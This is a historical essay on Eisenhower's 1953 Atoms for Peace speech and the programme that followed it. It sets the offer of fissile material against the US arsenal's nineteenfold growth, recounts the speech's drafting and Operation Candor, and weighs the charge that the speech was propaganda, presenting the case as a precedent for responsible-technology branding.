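# Atoms for Peace as a precedent for responsible-technology branding during an arms buildup

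## The nuclear arms race in 1953 and what Eisenhower proposed

Atoms for Peace was a speech that US President Dwight D. Eisenhower gave to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953, and the name was also used for the American programme of nuclear publicity, exports and training that followed. Eisenhower told the delegates how destructive nuclear weapons had become. He then proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and bomb material to a new international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and power generation. Over the next eight years, the US stockpile of nuclear weapons grew about nineteenfold.

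People still cite Atoms for Peace in arguments about other dangerous technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), because the US government offered to share the benefits of nuclear technology while building up its own nuclear arsenal.

### Fissile material and the two routes to a bomb

Nuclear reactors and bombs use the same process. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons can split more nuclei. When this process sustains itself, it is called a chain reaction. Reactor operators hold the chain reaction steady and use the heat, while in a bomb it multiplies until the device blows apart. Material that can sustain a chain reaction is called fissile, which for practical purposes means uranium-235 or plutonium.

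Collecting enough fissile material is the hardest step in building a bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) on the nuclear fuel cycle, and there are two ways to do it. One starts from uranium ore. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is difficult and expensive because both forms are the same element, so a plant has to separate them by a weight difference of about 1%. The first large American plants pumped uranium gas through hundreds of stages of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules crossed a little faster, according to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025).

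Most power reactors now run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched. Some research reactors use it as fuel, and weapons typically contain uranium enriched to 90% or more. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) points out that operators can reconfigure a plant that makes reactor fuel to make bomb material.

The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms in reactor fuel when uranium absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing then separates the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but used fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment. The Hiroshima bomb contained enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb plutonium, so both routes had worked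 by August 1945.

Civilian industry has peaceful reasons to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, so neither activity proves that a country wants a bomb. This overlap between civilian and military uses also explains why the United States tightly controlled reactor technology after the war. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, that whoever could build a reactor to generate power could build one to produce plutonium for weapons. Importing a reactor gives a country's engineers a start, but they still have to find a way to separate the plutonium, and then design and build a weapon.

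### The Baruch Plan

American officials saw the problem early and tried to solve it by treaty. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist. The board's report, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, was more radical than anything Eisenhower later proposed. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) observed that developing atomic energy for peace and developing it for bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". They therefore concluded that a ban on bombs policed only by inspectors would fail.

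The board's reasons were partly technical. Inspectors could not search effectively for a type of factory they did not know existed, and a single diffusion plant, the type with porous barriers, would need about 300 inspectors. The political reasons mattered more to the board. If every nation ran its own plants and merely promised not to make bombs, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start secret work. So the board proposed to put the dangerous activities under international control. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material, while nations would keep their research and power reactors. The board left the United States to decide later when it would stop making bombs.

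The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that he demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could block with its Security Council veto. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) highlights another provision, which made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The Soviet Union would have given up secrets when the United States had given up almost nothing and could still walk away.

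Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, then work out how to check compliance. The permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. At the end of December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, its opposition was enough to stop them.

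Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and find that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Oppenheimer thought Soviet refusal only partly explained the failure, and described the American plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

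### From monopoly to hydrogen bombs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The United States responded with a crash effort to build a hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and has no natural limit on its size. Oppenheimer and the other scientists on the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee opposed the project as unnecessary and morally problematic, but it went ahead. In November 1952 an American test device exploded with the force of ten million tons of TNT, more than 400 times the 23,000 tons of the Nagasaki bomb, and destroyed the Pacific island of Elugelab.

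By December 1953 the Soviet Union had also set off a device involving thermonuclear reactions, though Zaidi and Dafoe date its equivalent of the American hydrogen bomb to November 1955. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in October 1952.

These events removed much of what had made the 1946 plan conceivable. Baruch had offered to give up the American nuclear monopoly eventually and on conditions, but by 1953 the United States no longer had a monopoly to trade. Geologists had also found that uranium was more plentiful than people had believed in 1946, so a world authority that owned all the mines was no longer practical. Anyone proposing something new in 1953 had reason to look for a smaller scheme that two armed and mistrustful governments could begin without first agreeing on inspection.

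### The speech

Eisenhower told the delegates that he had meant much of the address for the American people. The first substantial part of the official text, the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), describes American striking power. The United States had conducted 42 test explosions since July 1945. Its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and its hydrogen weapons had yields equivalent to millions of tons of TNT. The stockpile, "which, of course, increases daily", had many times the explosive force of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War combined. One air group could deliver more destructive power than all the bombs that fell on Britain during the war. Eisenhower added that nuclear weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American armed services, and that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps could all use them.

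Eisenhower then warned that Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union also knew the secret of atomic weapons, and that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually learn it. He said that neither superior numbers of weapons nor spending on defence would prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack, though he promised to accelerate and expand the American warning and defence programme. An attacker would meet a "swift and resolute" response. He called it a fact that American forces could lay an aggressor's land waste, but in the same sentence denied that this expressed the true purpose of the United States, so a Soviet listener could hear a threat where a neutral listener heard a renunciation.

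Eisenhower then turned to diplomacy, listing Western requests for talks on Germany, Austria and Korea and welcoming a Soviet note that seemed to accept a four-power meeting. In November, the General Assembly had suggested that the powers principally involved seek a disarmament solution in private and report by September 1954. Eisenhower said the United States was "instantly prepared" to hold such talks on the atomic arms race. He said it would seek not only to reduce or eliminate military stocks of atomic material but also to put the material into the hands of people who could adapt it "to the arts of peace".

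Eisenhower proposed a fuel bank. Governments with nuclear stockpiles would begin at once to make joint contributions of ordinary uranium and fissile material to an International Atomic Energy Agency under the United Nations. Governments founded an agency with that name in 1957 but gave it a rather different job. The proposed agency would store and guard the material under conditions that scientists would make "essentially immune to surprise seizure". Its more important task would be to allocate the material for peaceful use. Experts would apply atomic energy to agriculture and medicine, and a special purpose would be to supply electricity to what Eisenhower called "the power-starved areas of the world". He left the ratio of contributions and the procedures to the private talks, and said that the Soviet Union must be one of the participants.

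Eisenhower conceded that the first contributions would be small, and limited all contributions to what "elementary prudence" allowed. He presented the modest scale as an advantage because governments could start without the mutual suspicion that came with any attempt at a complete system of worldwide inspection. This was how he applied the lesson of 1946, and it is where his proposal departs furthest from the thinking of the Acheson-Lilienthal board. Barnard and colleagues had held that inspection was necessary but would not be enough while nations ran their own plants. Under Eisenhower's proposal, nations would keep running their own plants, and the bank would open before anyone had settled the question of inspection.

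### What Eisenhower left out

In the speech, Eisenhower made a real offer to discuss the arms race, but he did not propose any limit on making or testing nuclear weapons. He named no ceiling, no halt to producing fissile material and no pause in tests that would apply before or during the talks.

The omission affects how much the fuel bank could have done for disarmament. Eisenhower told the Assembly that he would submit to Congress any plan that would, among other things, "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles". A bank can do that only if governments deposit material faster than they produce it. Suppose a country makes ten tons of fissile material in a year and deposits one. Its military stock has still grown by nine tons, even if everything it says about the deposit is true. The American stockpile was growing daily and deposits would start small,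 so the United States could have fully carried out the proposal and continued arming. Larger deposits later might have changed this, and a working bank might have built enough trust for a production limit. Eisenhower spoke of a first step, and it is fair to judge the proposal as one, though the text did not commit any government to a second.

He also said nothing about the countries that would receive the material. Summerscales describes the later programme as an exchange of nuclear know-how for a promise not to develop weapons, but the speech contains no such condition. Eisenhower had just warned that the knowledge would spread, perhaps to everyone, yet his remedy would give more countries the means to work with fissile material. The remedy is consistent with the warning if the spread was coming anyway and a supplier could steer it, but less consistent if supplying the material sped up the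 spread. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), the growth of existing arsenals and the spread of weapons to new states seemed closely related in the 1940s and 1950s, so people at the time had reason to care about both.

### Responsible-technology branding

One of Eisenhower's aims for any plan was to let "all peoples of all nations" see that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than about armaments. He also assured prospective partners that they would find the United States "a not unreasonable or ungenerous associate".

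Responsible-technology branding is a state's attempt to make others see it as the careful and generous holder of a dangerous technology, whether or not its conduct matches. The term can cover a government that restrains itself, shares what it has, and wants credit for both, as well as one that advertises generosity it doesn't intend to practise. The hard cases in between are governments that do share the technology but also have the weapons, and talk mostly about what they share.

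There is plenty of evidence from 1953 that officials planned the publicity. The Eisenhower Library holds official memoranda from July and August on Operation Candor, a project to tell the American public more about the nuclear danger, which show that officials were considering public opinion months before the speech. This planning is only weak evidence that they did not mean what they proposed, because an honest offer to the whole world also needs an audience, and a competent government would plan for one.

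The 1946 negotiations warn against looking for a single motive, because sincere and cynical people in the same government can support the same proposal in the same year. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed their plan could work. Within months the administration was using a version of that plan for propaganda, and one historian they cite argues that Baruch designed his version for that purpose from the start. What a government later does with its nuclear material and factories is better evidence of how far the brand was true.

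## How the US arsenal grew while the programme ran

Eisenhower gave no figure for the American stockpile in his speech, and later administrations kept the number secret until after the Cold War. The Department of Energy published yearly totals in the 1990s in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The table shows five of those years. Explosive power is in megatons (millions of tons of TNT), and dividing it by the number of warheads gives the average yield.

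| Year | Warheads | Multiple of 1953 | Total megatons | Multiple of 1953 | Average yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1 | 73 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2.1 | 2,880 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 6.3 | 17,304 | 238 | 2.4 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 15.9 | 20,491 | 281 | 1.1 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 19.0 | 10,948 | 150 | 0.5 |

Between 1953 and 1955 the number of warheads doubled. Their combined explosive power rose fortyfold because hydrogen bombs began entering the stockpile. About 70% of the warheads added between 1953 and 1961 came after 1958. In 1960 alone, factories built 7,178, or about twenty a day.

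The US arsenal gained weapons in 1961 even though its total megatonnage fell, so the drop wasn't disarmament. The government retired 1,571 weapons that year and built 5,162. The retired weapons must have averaged at least six megatons each to account for the lost explosive power. The military was replacing a fairly small number of very large bombs with thousands of smaller ones, so it could strike more targets than before.

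### Why the stockpile grew so fast

Eisenhower took office believing that defence spending at the level he inherited from Truman would weaken the economy on which long-term security depended. Annual spending had risen from $13.5 billion to $50 billion in Truman's last three years, according to the Idaho National Laboratory. Eisenhower's defence policy, the New Look, relied more on the threat of nuclear retaliation and less on large standing armies. NSC 162/2, a National Security Council paper, set out the policy in October 1953, about six weeks before the UN speech.

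In paragraph 39b of that paper, the Council decided that in a war the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The quotation comes from Smith's *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, which also reports that the State and Defense Departments already disagreed about what the sentence meant. Even so, when Eisenhower told the General Assembly that nuclear weapons had nearly conventional status, he came close to describing his own new policy.

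Nuclear weapons did look cheap. The Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear material and warheads and developed its reactors. In fiscal year 1953 it spent about $2.0 billion on operations and new plant (Atomic Energy Commission, 1957), or about 4% of a $50 billion defence budget. The armed services paid separately for the bombers and their crews, so the full cost of a nuclear strategy was much higher. But each extra warhead was getting cheaper. Between fiscal 1954 and 1956 the Commission's spending on nuclear materials and weapons rose by 61%, while the number of warheads built each year rose by almost 160%.

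Rivalry between the services also encouraged the buildup. Under the New Look, a service without nuclear weapons could expect to lose money to one that had them. The Air Force had its bombers, the Army wanted atomic artillery and anti-aircraft missiles, and the Navy wanted bombs for its carriers and later missiles for its submarines. The declassified totals are not broken down by service, so they can't show how much this rivalry mattered. They do fit the explanation, because the average yield fell from 3.2 megatons in 1957 to 0.5 in 1961, as one would expect if most of the new weapons were for the battlefield and air defence. The Atomic Energy Commission was by then putting "additional stress on defensive weapons".

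Fear of the Soviet Union explains why the United States armed, but it explains the scale less well. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), the United States led the Soviet Union in numbers of weapons by six to ten years during the buildup. But American planners did not know the true Soviet numbers and tended to fear the worst.

### What Eisenhower inherited and what he chose

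The buildup began before Eisenhower took office. The stockpile grew from 170 warheads in 1949 to 841 in 1952, and Truman ordered the plants that would make much more growth possible. According to *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the Department of Energy's history of American production, the Commission approved two more buildings at its Oak Ridge enrichment plant in Tennessee after the first Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950. It began a second plant at Paducah, Kentucky, in 1951 and a third at Portsmouth, Ohio, in 1952.

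The Atomic Energy Commission received $3.3 billion for plant and equipment for fiscal 1953, which began in July 1952 while Truman was still president, and $267 million for the next two years combined. The Commission (1956) reported that every plant authorised in the construction programme of July 1952 was running by the middle of 1956. American output of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium rose more than elevenfold, from 6,766 kilograms in 1953 to 76,557 in 1960, and nearly all of the increase came from plants started under Truman.

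Eisenhower could still have cancelled or slowed some of the construction, but his administration spent about $2.4 billion finishing it between mid-1953 and mid-1956. It ran the plants hard once they were ready, and adopted a strategy that gave the services a reason to ask for the output. Enriched uranium can be stored or used in reactors, so Truman's 1952 order for an enrichment plant did not commit the government to building 7,178 warheads in 1960. It seems fair to say that Eisenhower decided to use the capacity Truman had ordered to make weapons. The last year in the table falls partly under John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, so the growth under Eisenhower was about sixteenfold.

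### The peaceful offer in kilograms

Physics Today's *Atoms for Peace Proposal* reported that in November 1954 the American delegate Henry Cabot Lodge told the United Nations that the United States would make 100 kilograms of fissionable reactor fuel available to the proposed international agency. A secret draft staff paper from the same year, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, had recommended setting aside 100 kilograms of uranium-235, contained in uranium enriched to 20% or less, for research reactors abroad. The staff considered uranium enriched to 10% or less useless for weapons in any amount. Between 10 and 20%, they thought that limits on quantity would make a weapon barely possible in theory, and that building one in practice would take "the utmost ingenuity".

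The 100 kilograms on offer was expected to supply between three and fifty research reactors, so it was a useful amount, but it was tiny compared with weapons production. The United States produced 13,851 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium in 1954, so the offer equalled 0.7% of that year's output, or less than three days' production.

In June 1955 the government doubled its offer of 100 kilograms, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atoms-for-Peace Programme*. On 22 February 1956 Eisenhower released 40,000 kilograms of uranium-235, half for use at home and half for friendly countries. The American Presidency Project's *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available* records that in July 1957 he raised the total to 100,000 kilograms, again divided equally.

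| Year | Uranium-235 allocated for use abroad, running total (kg) | US output of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium that year (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 100 | 13,851 |
| 1955 | 200 | 22,809 |
| 1956 | 20,200 | 41,004 |
| 1957 | 50,000 | 48,591 |

By 1957 the foreign allocation was about as large as a full year's production, but it was only permission to sell or lease the material. The 1956 release would supply power reactors abroad over their expected working lives, with smaller amounts in the early years. Demand was also limited. When Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, announced the release, he said that countries with water power, coal or oil would for some time find conventional power stations cheaper. At the end of 1956 ten partner countries had announced plans for 15 reactors in total, only three of which would generate power.

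The table's comparison of uranium for export with uranium for bombs is reasonable at 20% enrichment, the limit for most exports. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a kilogram of uranium-235 at that level takes nearly 90% as much effort as a kilogram at weapons grade, because most of the work goes into the first stages. For ordinary power-reactor fuel the proportion is closer to half, so the table, if anything, overstates the peaceful offer.

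The Commission's budget was just as lopsided. Its operations cost $1.6 billion in fiscal 1956, with 80% going to nuclear materials and weapons and 11% to reactor development, which covered submarine and aircraft reactors as well as civilian ones. Even if all the reactor development and all the scientific and medical research are counted as peaceful, the peaceful share is about 16%. At the end of 1956 the Commission had 13 reactors making material for weapons and four experimental civilian power reactors.

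Foreign audiences in 1954 could not compare the 100-kilogram set-aside with US output, because the output figures were secret. The Operations Coordinating Board, the White House body that coordinated foreign policy actions, noted in December 1954 that officials were using the set-aside as "concrete evidence of U.S. intentions" and to answer Soviet charges that Washington was watering down the original idea.

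### Could the offer have drawn uranium away from weapons?

Defenders of the fuel bank can argue that its purpose was arms control, since nobody could put the material it held in a bomb. Eisenhower reasoned partly along these lines in private, and the idea was older than his presidency. In NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper, Truman's officials estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 fission bombs by mid-1954, enough to hit about a hundred targets if half got through. Nuclear Policy 101 recounts that they thought eliminating stocks of fissile material and limiting new production might postpone that danger indefinitely. But they added that this would in effect mean destroying every plant that could make the material in large amounts, which Eisenhower did not propose.

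A bank could still have helped the United States in relative terms, because equal deposits take a larger share of the smaller stockpile. Suppose one country has 100 units of material and its rival has 20. If each deposits 10, the first loses a tenth of its stock and the second loses half. The United States would have gained this advantage only if the deposits were large and the Soviet Union took part.

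From 1945 to the end of 1953, the United States produced about 19,900 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If Eisenhower had put 20,000 kilograms into a bank when he gave the speech, he would have given up the equivalent of all of it. When he allocated that amount to friendly countries in 1956, it equalled about six months' production. By 1960, it equalled about three months' production.

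From 1954 to 1961 the United States produced about 418,000 kilograms. The programme would have diverted 12% of this if all 50,000 kilograms allocated for use abroad had been exported by 1961 and would otherwise have gone into weapons. As a crude estimate, if the stockpile's growth had shrunk in proportion, the stockpile would have grown about seventeenfold instead of nineteenfold. Including the 50,000 kilograms for American reactors raises the share diverted to 24%.

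Both figures are upper limits. The foreign allocation, spread evenly over twenty years, would have taken 2,500 kilograms a year, about 3% of output in 1960. The calculation also leaves out plutonium, so the share of all fissile material was even smaller.

The large releases also did not depend on the other condition, Soviet participation. Eisenhower barred the Soviet Union and its satellites from receiving any of the 1956 uranium and asked for no Soviet deposit in return. The original idea survived mainly in an offer to the future International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower (1956) made in *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute*. The United States would give the agency access to 5,000 kilograms and then match whatever all the other members supplied until July 1960. A large Soviet contribution would therefore have required an equally large American one, and Eisenhower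 named no ceiling. This is the best evidence that diversion remained a real aim. But the initial 5,000 kilograms came out of the 20,000 he had already promised to friendly countries, so it added nothing to the total.

The Commission's 1954 staff paper, however, assured senior officials that helping foreign countries with research reactors would cause no "significant diversion of fissionable material or trained personnel" from the weapons programme, and it presented this protection of weapons production as a merit of the plan. Officials may still have had grander hopes for a later stage with Soviet deposits, but they designed the part of the programme that went ahead so that it would not affect the arsenal.

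### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States and the Soviet Union did show restraint on nuclear testing while the programme ran. They and Britain had all stopped testing by early November 1958, while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. No treaty required the pause, which lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later.

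Fear of fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions, was a major reason for the pause in nuclear testing. The Atomic Energy Commission counted 28 American servicemen, 239 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat exposed to fallout from one American test in the Pacific in 1954. More people came to understand the danger in the following years. *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019) describes this change as coinciding with the effort to build a peaceful nuclear industry. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a system for detecting secret tests. Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing as soon as they finished.

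Atoms for Peace probably had little to do with the testing moratorium. Eisenhower had proposed no limit on testing in 1953, and the governments negotiated the test ban separately from the new agency. The programme may have helped indirectly. Eisenhower argued in 1956 that the talks on founding the agency had kept open a channel for peaceful discussion, and the United Nations scientific conference of 1955, which grew out of the programme, had given scientists from both sides practice in meeting on technical subjects. This plausibly made the 1958 meeting easier to arrange, but fallout and progress on detection are enough to explain the moratorium.

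The moratorium applied only to explosions, so factories could keep building weapon types the military had already tested. American enrichment plants produced more uranium-235 in 1961 than in any earlier year, and the stockpile tripled between 1958 and 1961.

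## Where the speech came from, and whether it was psychological warfare

The speech of December 1953 began as a plan to tell Americans how dangerous the arms race had become. For most of the year the drafts did not propose sharing nuclear material. Eisenhower thought of the fuel bank in August, while his speechwriters were struggling to find anything hopeful to say. Historians still disagree about whether he meant it mainly as a step towards arms control or as a move in the propaganda contest with Moscow.

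### The Oppenheimer panel and Operation Candor

In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a group of consultants to reexamine American strategy in the stalled United Nations disarmament talks. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, which included Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had long advised the government on science, and Allen Dulles, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. They finished their report, *Armaments and American Policy*, in January 1953, just as Truman was leaving office.

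According to Hewlett and Holl's official history, *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the panel reasoned that the Soviet Union might always have fewer bombs than the United States, but within a decade would have enough to ruin America beyond recovery. Oppenheimer made a similar point publicly that summer in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would be little comfort once the Russians had their two-thousandth. The American stockpile passed 20,000 in 1961.

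The panel saw no real sign that disarmament talks would lead to an agreement, and it mainly blamed the Soviet Union. It advised the United States to withdraw from the UN discussions and find better ways to communicate with Soviet leaders. Its first recommendation was "candor" towards the American public, by which it meant that officials should say how many weapons there were and how fast the number was growing. The panel thought Americans were complacent and doubted that the facts would make them hysterical.

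Eisenhower liked the idea and took it to the National Security Council in February. But he also valued secrecy, and Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson warned that the facts would frighten people. On 31 March the Council discussed using atomic bombs in the Korean War. According to the minutes, Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "taboos" around the use of atomic weapons. Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using one for the time being.

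In May, a committee of the Council reported on candour. It dropped the idea of publishing stockpile numbers and proposed describing the weapons' destructive power instead, perhaps by the area one could devastate. Chernus shows in *Candor And Korea* that the committee also wanted to teach the public that an atomic weapon "differs only in degree from other weapons", because a public that believed this would leave the government freer to act. Later that month Eisenhower decided that officials should stop mentioning thermonuclear weapons altogether.

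The White House gave Operation Candor to C. D. Jackson, a magazine editor who had become Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare. Jackson wanted it to help Americans adjust to "an enduring condition of national emergency". James Lambie, who ran the project, told the White House chief of staff that candidness was "a mere tool" and that the operation was largely inspirational. The administration needed voters to accept high taxes and military spending for years. The Oppenheimer panel had also wanted public support, but it had hoped to win it by publishing the numbers.

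### How the fuel bank entered the speech

Jackson tried all summer to write the speech but failed. However he described thermonuclear weapons, he produced a gruesome story of destruction, and Eisenhower said that people could not reach an intelligent understanding in an atmosphere of fear. By early September Jackson and some friends in advertising had designed a series of seven television programmes, with Eisenhower to open the first. Then the plan leaked to the press, senior officials began to contradict one another in public about the Soviet threat, and the series never ran.

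The officials were arguing about a test the Soviet Union had conducted on 12 August. Within a week of the test, American scientists had concluded that the explosion involved a thermonuclear reaction. According to Hewlett and Holl, nobody in Washington had firm proof that the Soviet Union possessed a usable hydrogen bomb, but Strauss and others assumed it did. Supporters of candour could argue that the United States now had fewer secrets to protect, and opponents could argue that it should guard the remaining ones more closely. On 8 October Eisenhower told reporters that he would not disclose details of American nuclear strength, and the press concluded that Operation Candor was dead.

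The administration was also short of diplomatic initiatives. Stalin had died in March, and in April Eisenhower had invited the new Soviet leaders to help "turn the tide of history". Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, pointed out at a Cabinet meeting in July that the public had seen no real follow-up. In early September, Dulles suggested a spectacular effort to relax world tensions. Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, thought such proposals were valuable less because Moscow might accept them than because of what the United States could do if Moscow refused.

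Eisenhower had a simpler idea of his own, and on 10 September he asked Cutler to pass it to Strauss and Jackson. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each give the United Nations "X Kilograms of fissionable material" for peaceful uses.

Strauss at first saw little point in the proposal. He asked what good the deposits would do if both countries kept large amounts in weapons, and how anyone would protect the material from an aggressor. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* summarises his reply to Eisenhower, a memo of 17 September. Strauss thought the proposal deserved more study but was impractical for now, because the United States knew too little about Soviet stocks and production. But he was already beginning to warm to it. He and Jackson discussed it over breakfast at a Washington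 club, so they called it Project Wheaties, after the cereal.

Strauss then wrote a much more drastic plan than the one Eisenhower eventually announced. All uranium and thorium mines would close for ten years. The United States and the Soviet Union would each shut down every plutonium-producing reactor except one, which would make isotopes for research. Every month the nuclear powers would deliver a fixed amount of fissile material to a world authority. To keep the material safe, the authority would dilute it and store it in underground tanks somewhere as remote as Ascension Island, or spread it over many sites.

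Strauss insisted that any plan must be "clearly and unequivocally advantageous" to the United States, and that the country must gain from proposing it even if the Soviet Union said no. Ten years without new uranium would presumably have preserved the American lead, but it would also have slowed the growth of the American arsenal. The Atomic Energy Commission received 3,700 tons of uranium concentrate in 1953, and the plants it was running or building would need 9,150 tons a year at full capacity. Stored and recycled uranium could have supplied them for a while, but hardly for ten years at that rate.

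The final speech included none of the closures. Eisenhower kept the contributions of material, but instead of storing it in underground tanks, he proposed using it for electricity, medicine and farming. Hewlett and Holl write that he "had moved far beyond" Strauss's proposal. That is true of the peaceful uses, but the speech was weaker than Strauss's plan as arms control because it no longer limited anyone's production.

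Late in October Jackson began drafting a speech for the General Assembly, which would give Eisenhower a world audience. He took the grim statistics from the old Candor drafts, a survey of the world's trouble spots from a State Department paper, and the pool of material from Strauss. On 6 November he read his second draft aloud to Eisenhower, Strauss and Lodge. Wilson and his deputy at the Defense Department, Roger Kyes, attacked the fifth draft at the end of the month, but Jackson carried on.

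Eisenhower reviewed the sixth draft on the morning of 3 December, five days before the speech. At another meeting that morning he ordered "a blank wall" between all secret information and Oppenheimer, whose panel had started the project. He did so because a former congressional aide had alleged that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent.

The British and French leaders had not heard about the plan, so Eisenhower presented it to them at a conference in Bermuda. Strauss explained the pool to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, who predicted that it would be difficult to establish but agreed to support it. Churchill asked for only minor changes to the speech. His own priority was a return to close British-American nuclear cooperation, which he pressed for in a private meeting on 5 December, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower and Churchill Discuss Atomic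 Weapons, Nuclear Cooperation*. On the flight to New York on 8 December, Eisenhower edited the speech line by line while Dulles, Strauss and others helped staple the copies.

The final text kept some of the panel's candour. Eisenhower broke his rule from May by describing the power of hydrogen weapons. But he left out the stockpile figures, which the panel had most wanted the public to have.

### Fear, hope and the taboo

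Several scholars read the speech as propaganda first and diplomacy second. The rhetoric scholar Martin Medhurst analyses its wording as strategic, and the historian Kenneth Osgood places it within the government's wider propaganda effort. Chernus focuses on fear. Eisenhower's advisers worried that too little fear would make Americans unwilling to pay for the Cold War, and that too much might lead to panic or excessive military spending. A speech about the nuclear danger therefore had to both frighten and reassure people.

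The drafting history supports Chernus on this point. Eisenhower rejected draft after draft as too bleak, and the fuel bank finally gave Jackson the hopeful ending he needed. But this doesn't show that Eisenhower didn't care whether the bank worked, because a president who wanted both a better speech and a real agreement would have been just as pleased with the idea.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Kuznick (2011) makes the more serious accusation that Eisenhower decided to destroy the taboo by drawing attention to the benefits of atomic energy. He connects the speech to the March conversation about the taboo. He also quotes Stefan Possony, a Defense Department consultant to the Psychological Strategy Board, who had advised that people would accept the atomic bomb "far more readily" if the government was also using atomic energy for constructive ends. The board planned psychological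 warfare until the Operations Coordinating Board replaced it.

Possony's advice shows that someone inside the government had seen the connection. The committee that reported on candour in May also wanted the public to think of atomic weapons as ordinary ones, and Eisenhower came close to describing them that way in the speech. But this evidence doesn't link the taboo to the fuel bank. The March conversation was about Korea, and Eisenhower suggested the bank more than five months later, for reasons that Hewlett and Holl can explain without Possony. Eisenhower also spent the first part of the speech telling people how terrible the new weapons were, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were trying to make them more acceptable.

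Kuznick has better evidence from later in the decade. Project Plowshare was an Atomic Energy Commission programme to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, and Strauss admitted that one purpose was to create "a climate of world opinion that is more favorable to weapons development and tests". By then at least one senior official was applying Possony's reasoning, but the evidence that the December 1953 speech was psychological warfare remains circumstantial.

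### What Eisenhower hoped to get from Moscow

Hewlett and Holl begin their account a week after the November 1952 election, when an Atomic Energy Commission official secretly told Eisenhower about the first hydrogen bomb test. Eisenhower replied that the United States had no need to build "enough destructive power to destroy everything". He also worried that some junior officer might decide to use nuclear weapons like any other weapon. Hewlett and Holl therefore see the speech as the result of his hope, held since his first weeks in office, to stop the danger from growing and if possible reduce it. The historian Thomas Soapes also takes Eisenhower's wish for nuclear disarmament seriously.

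Hewlett and Holl's book is an official history, so it is limited as evidence of the government's motives. But they worked from the Commission's own files and included the awkward parts. They report Strauss's campaign against Oppenheimer in detail and question whether a technology that had done so much to create distrust could now bring countries together.

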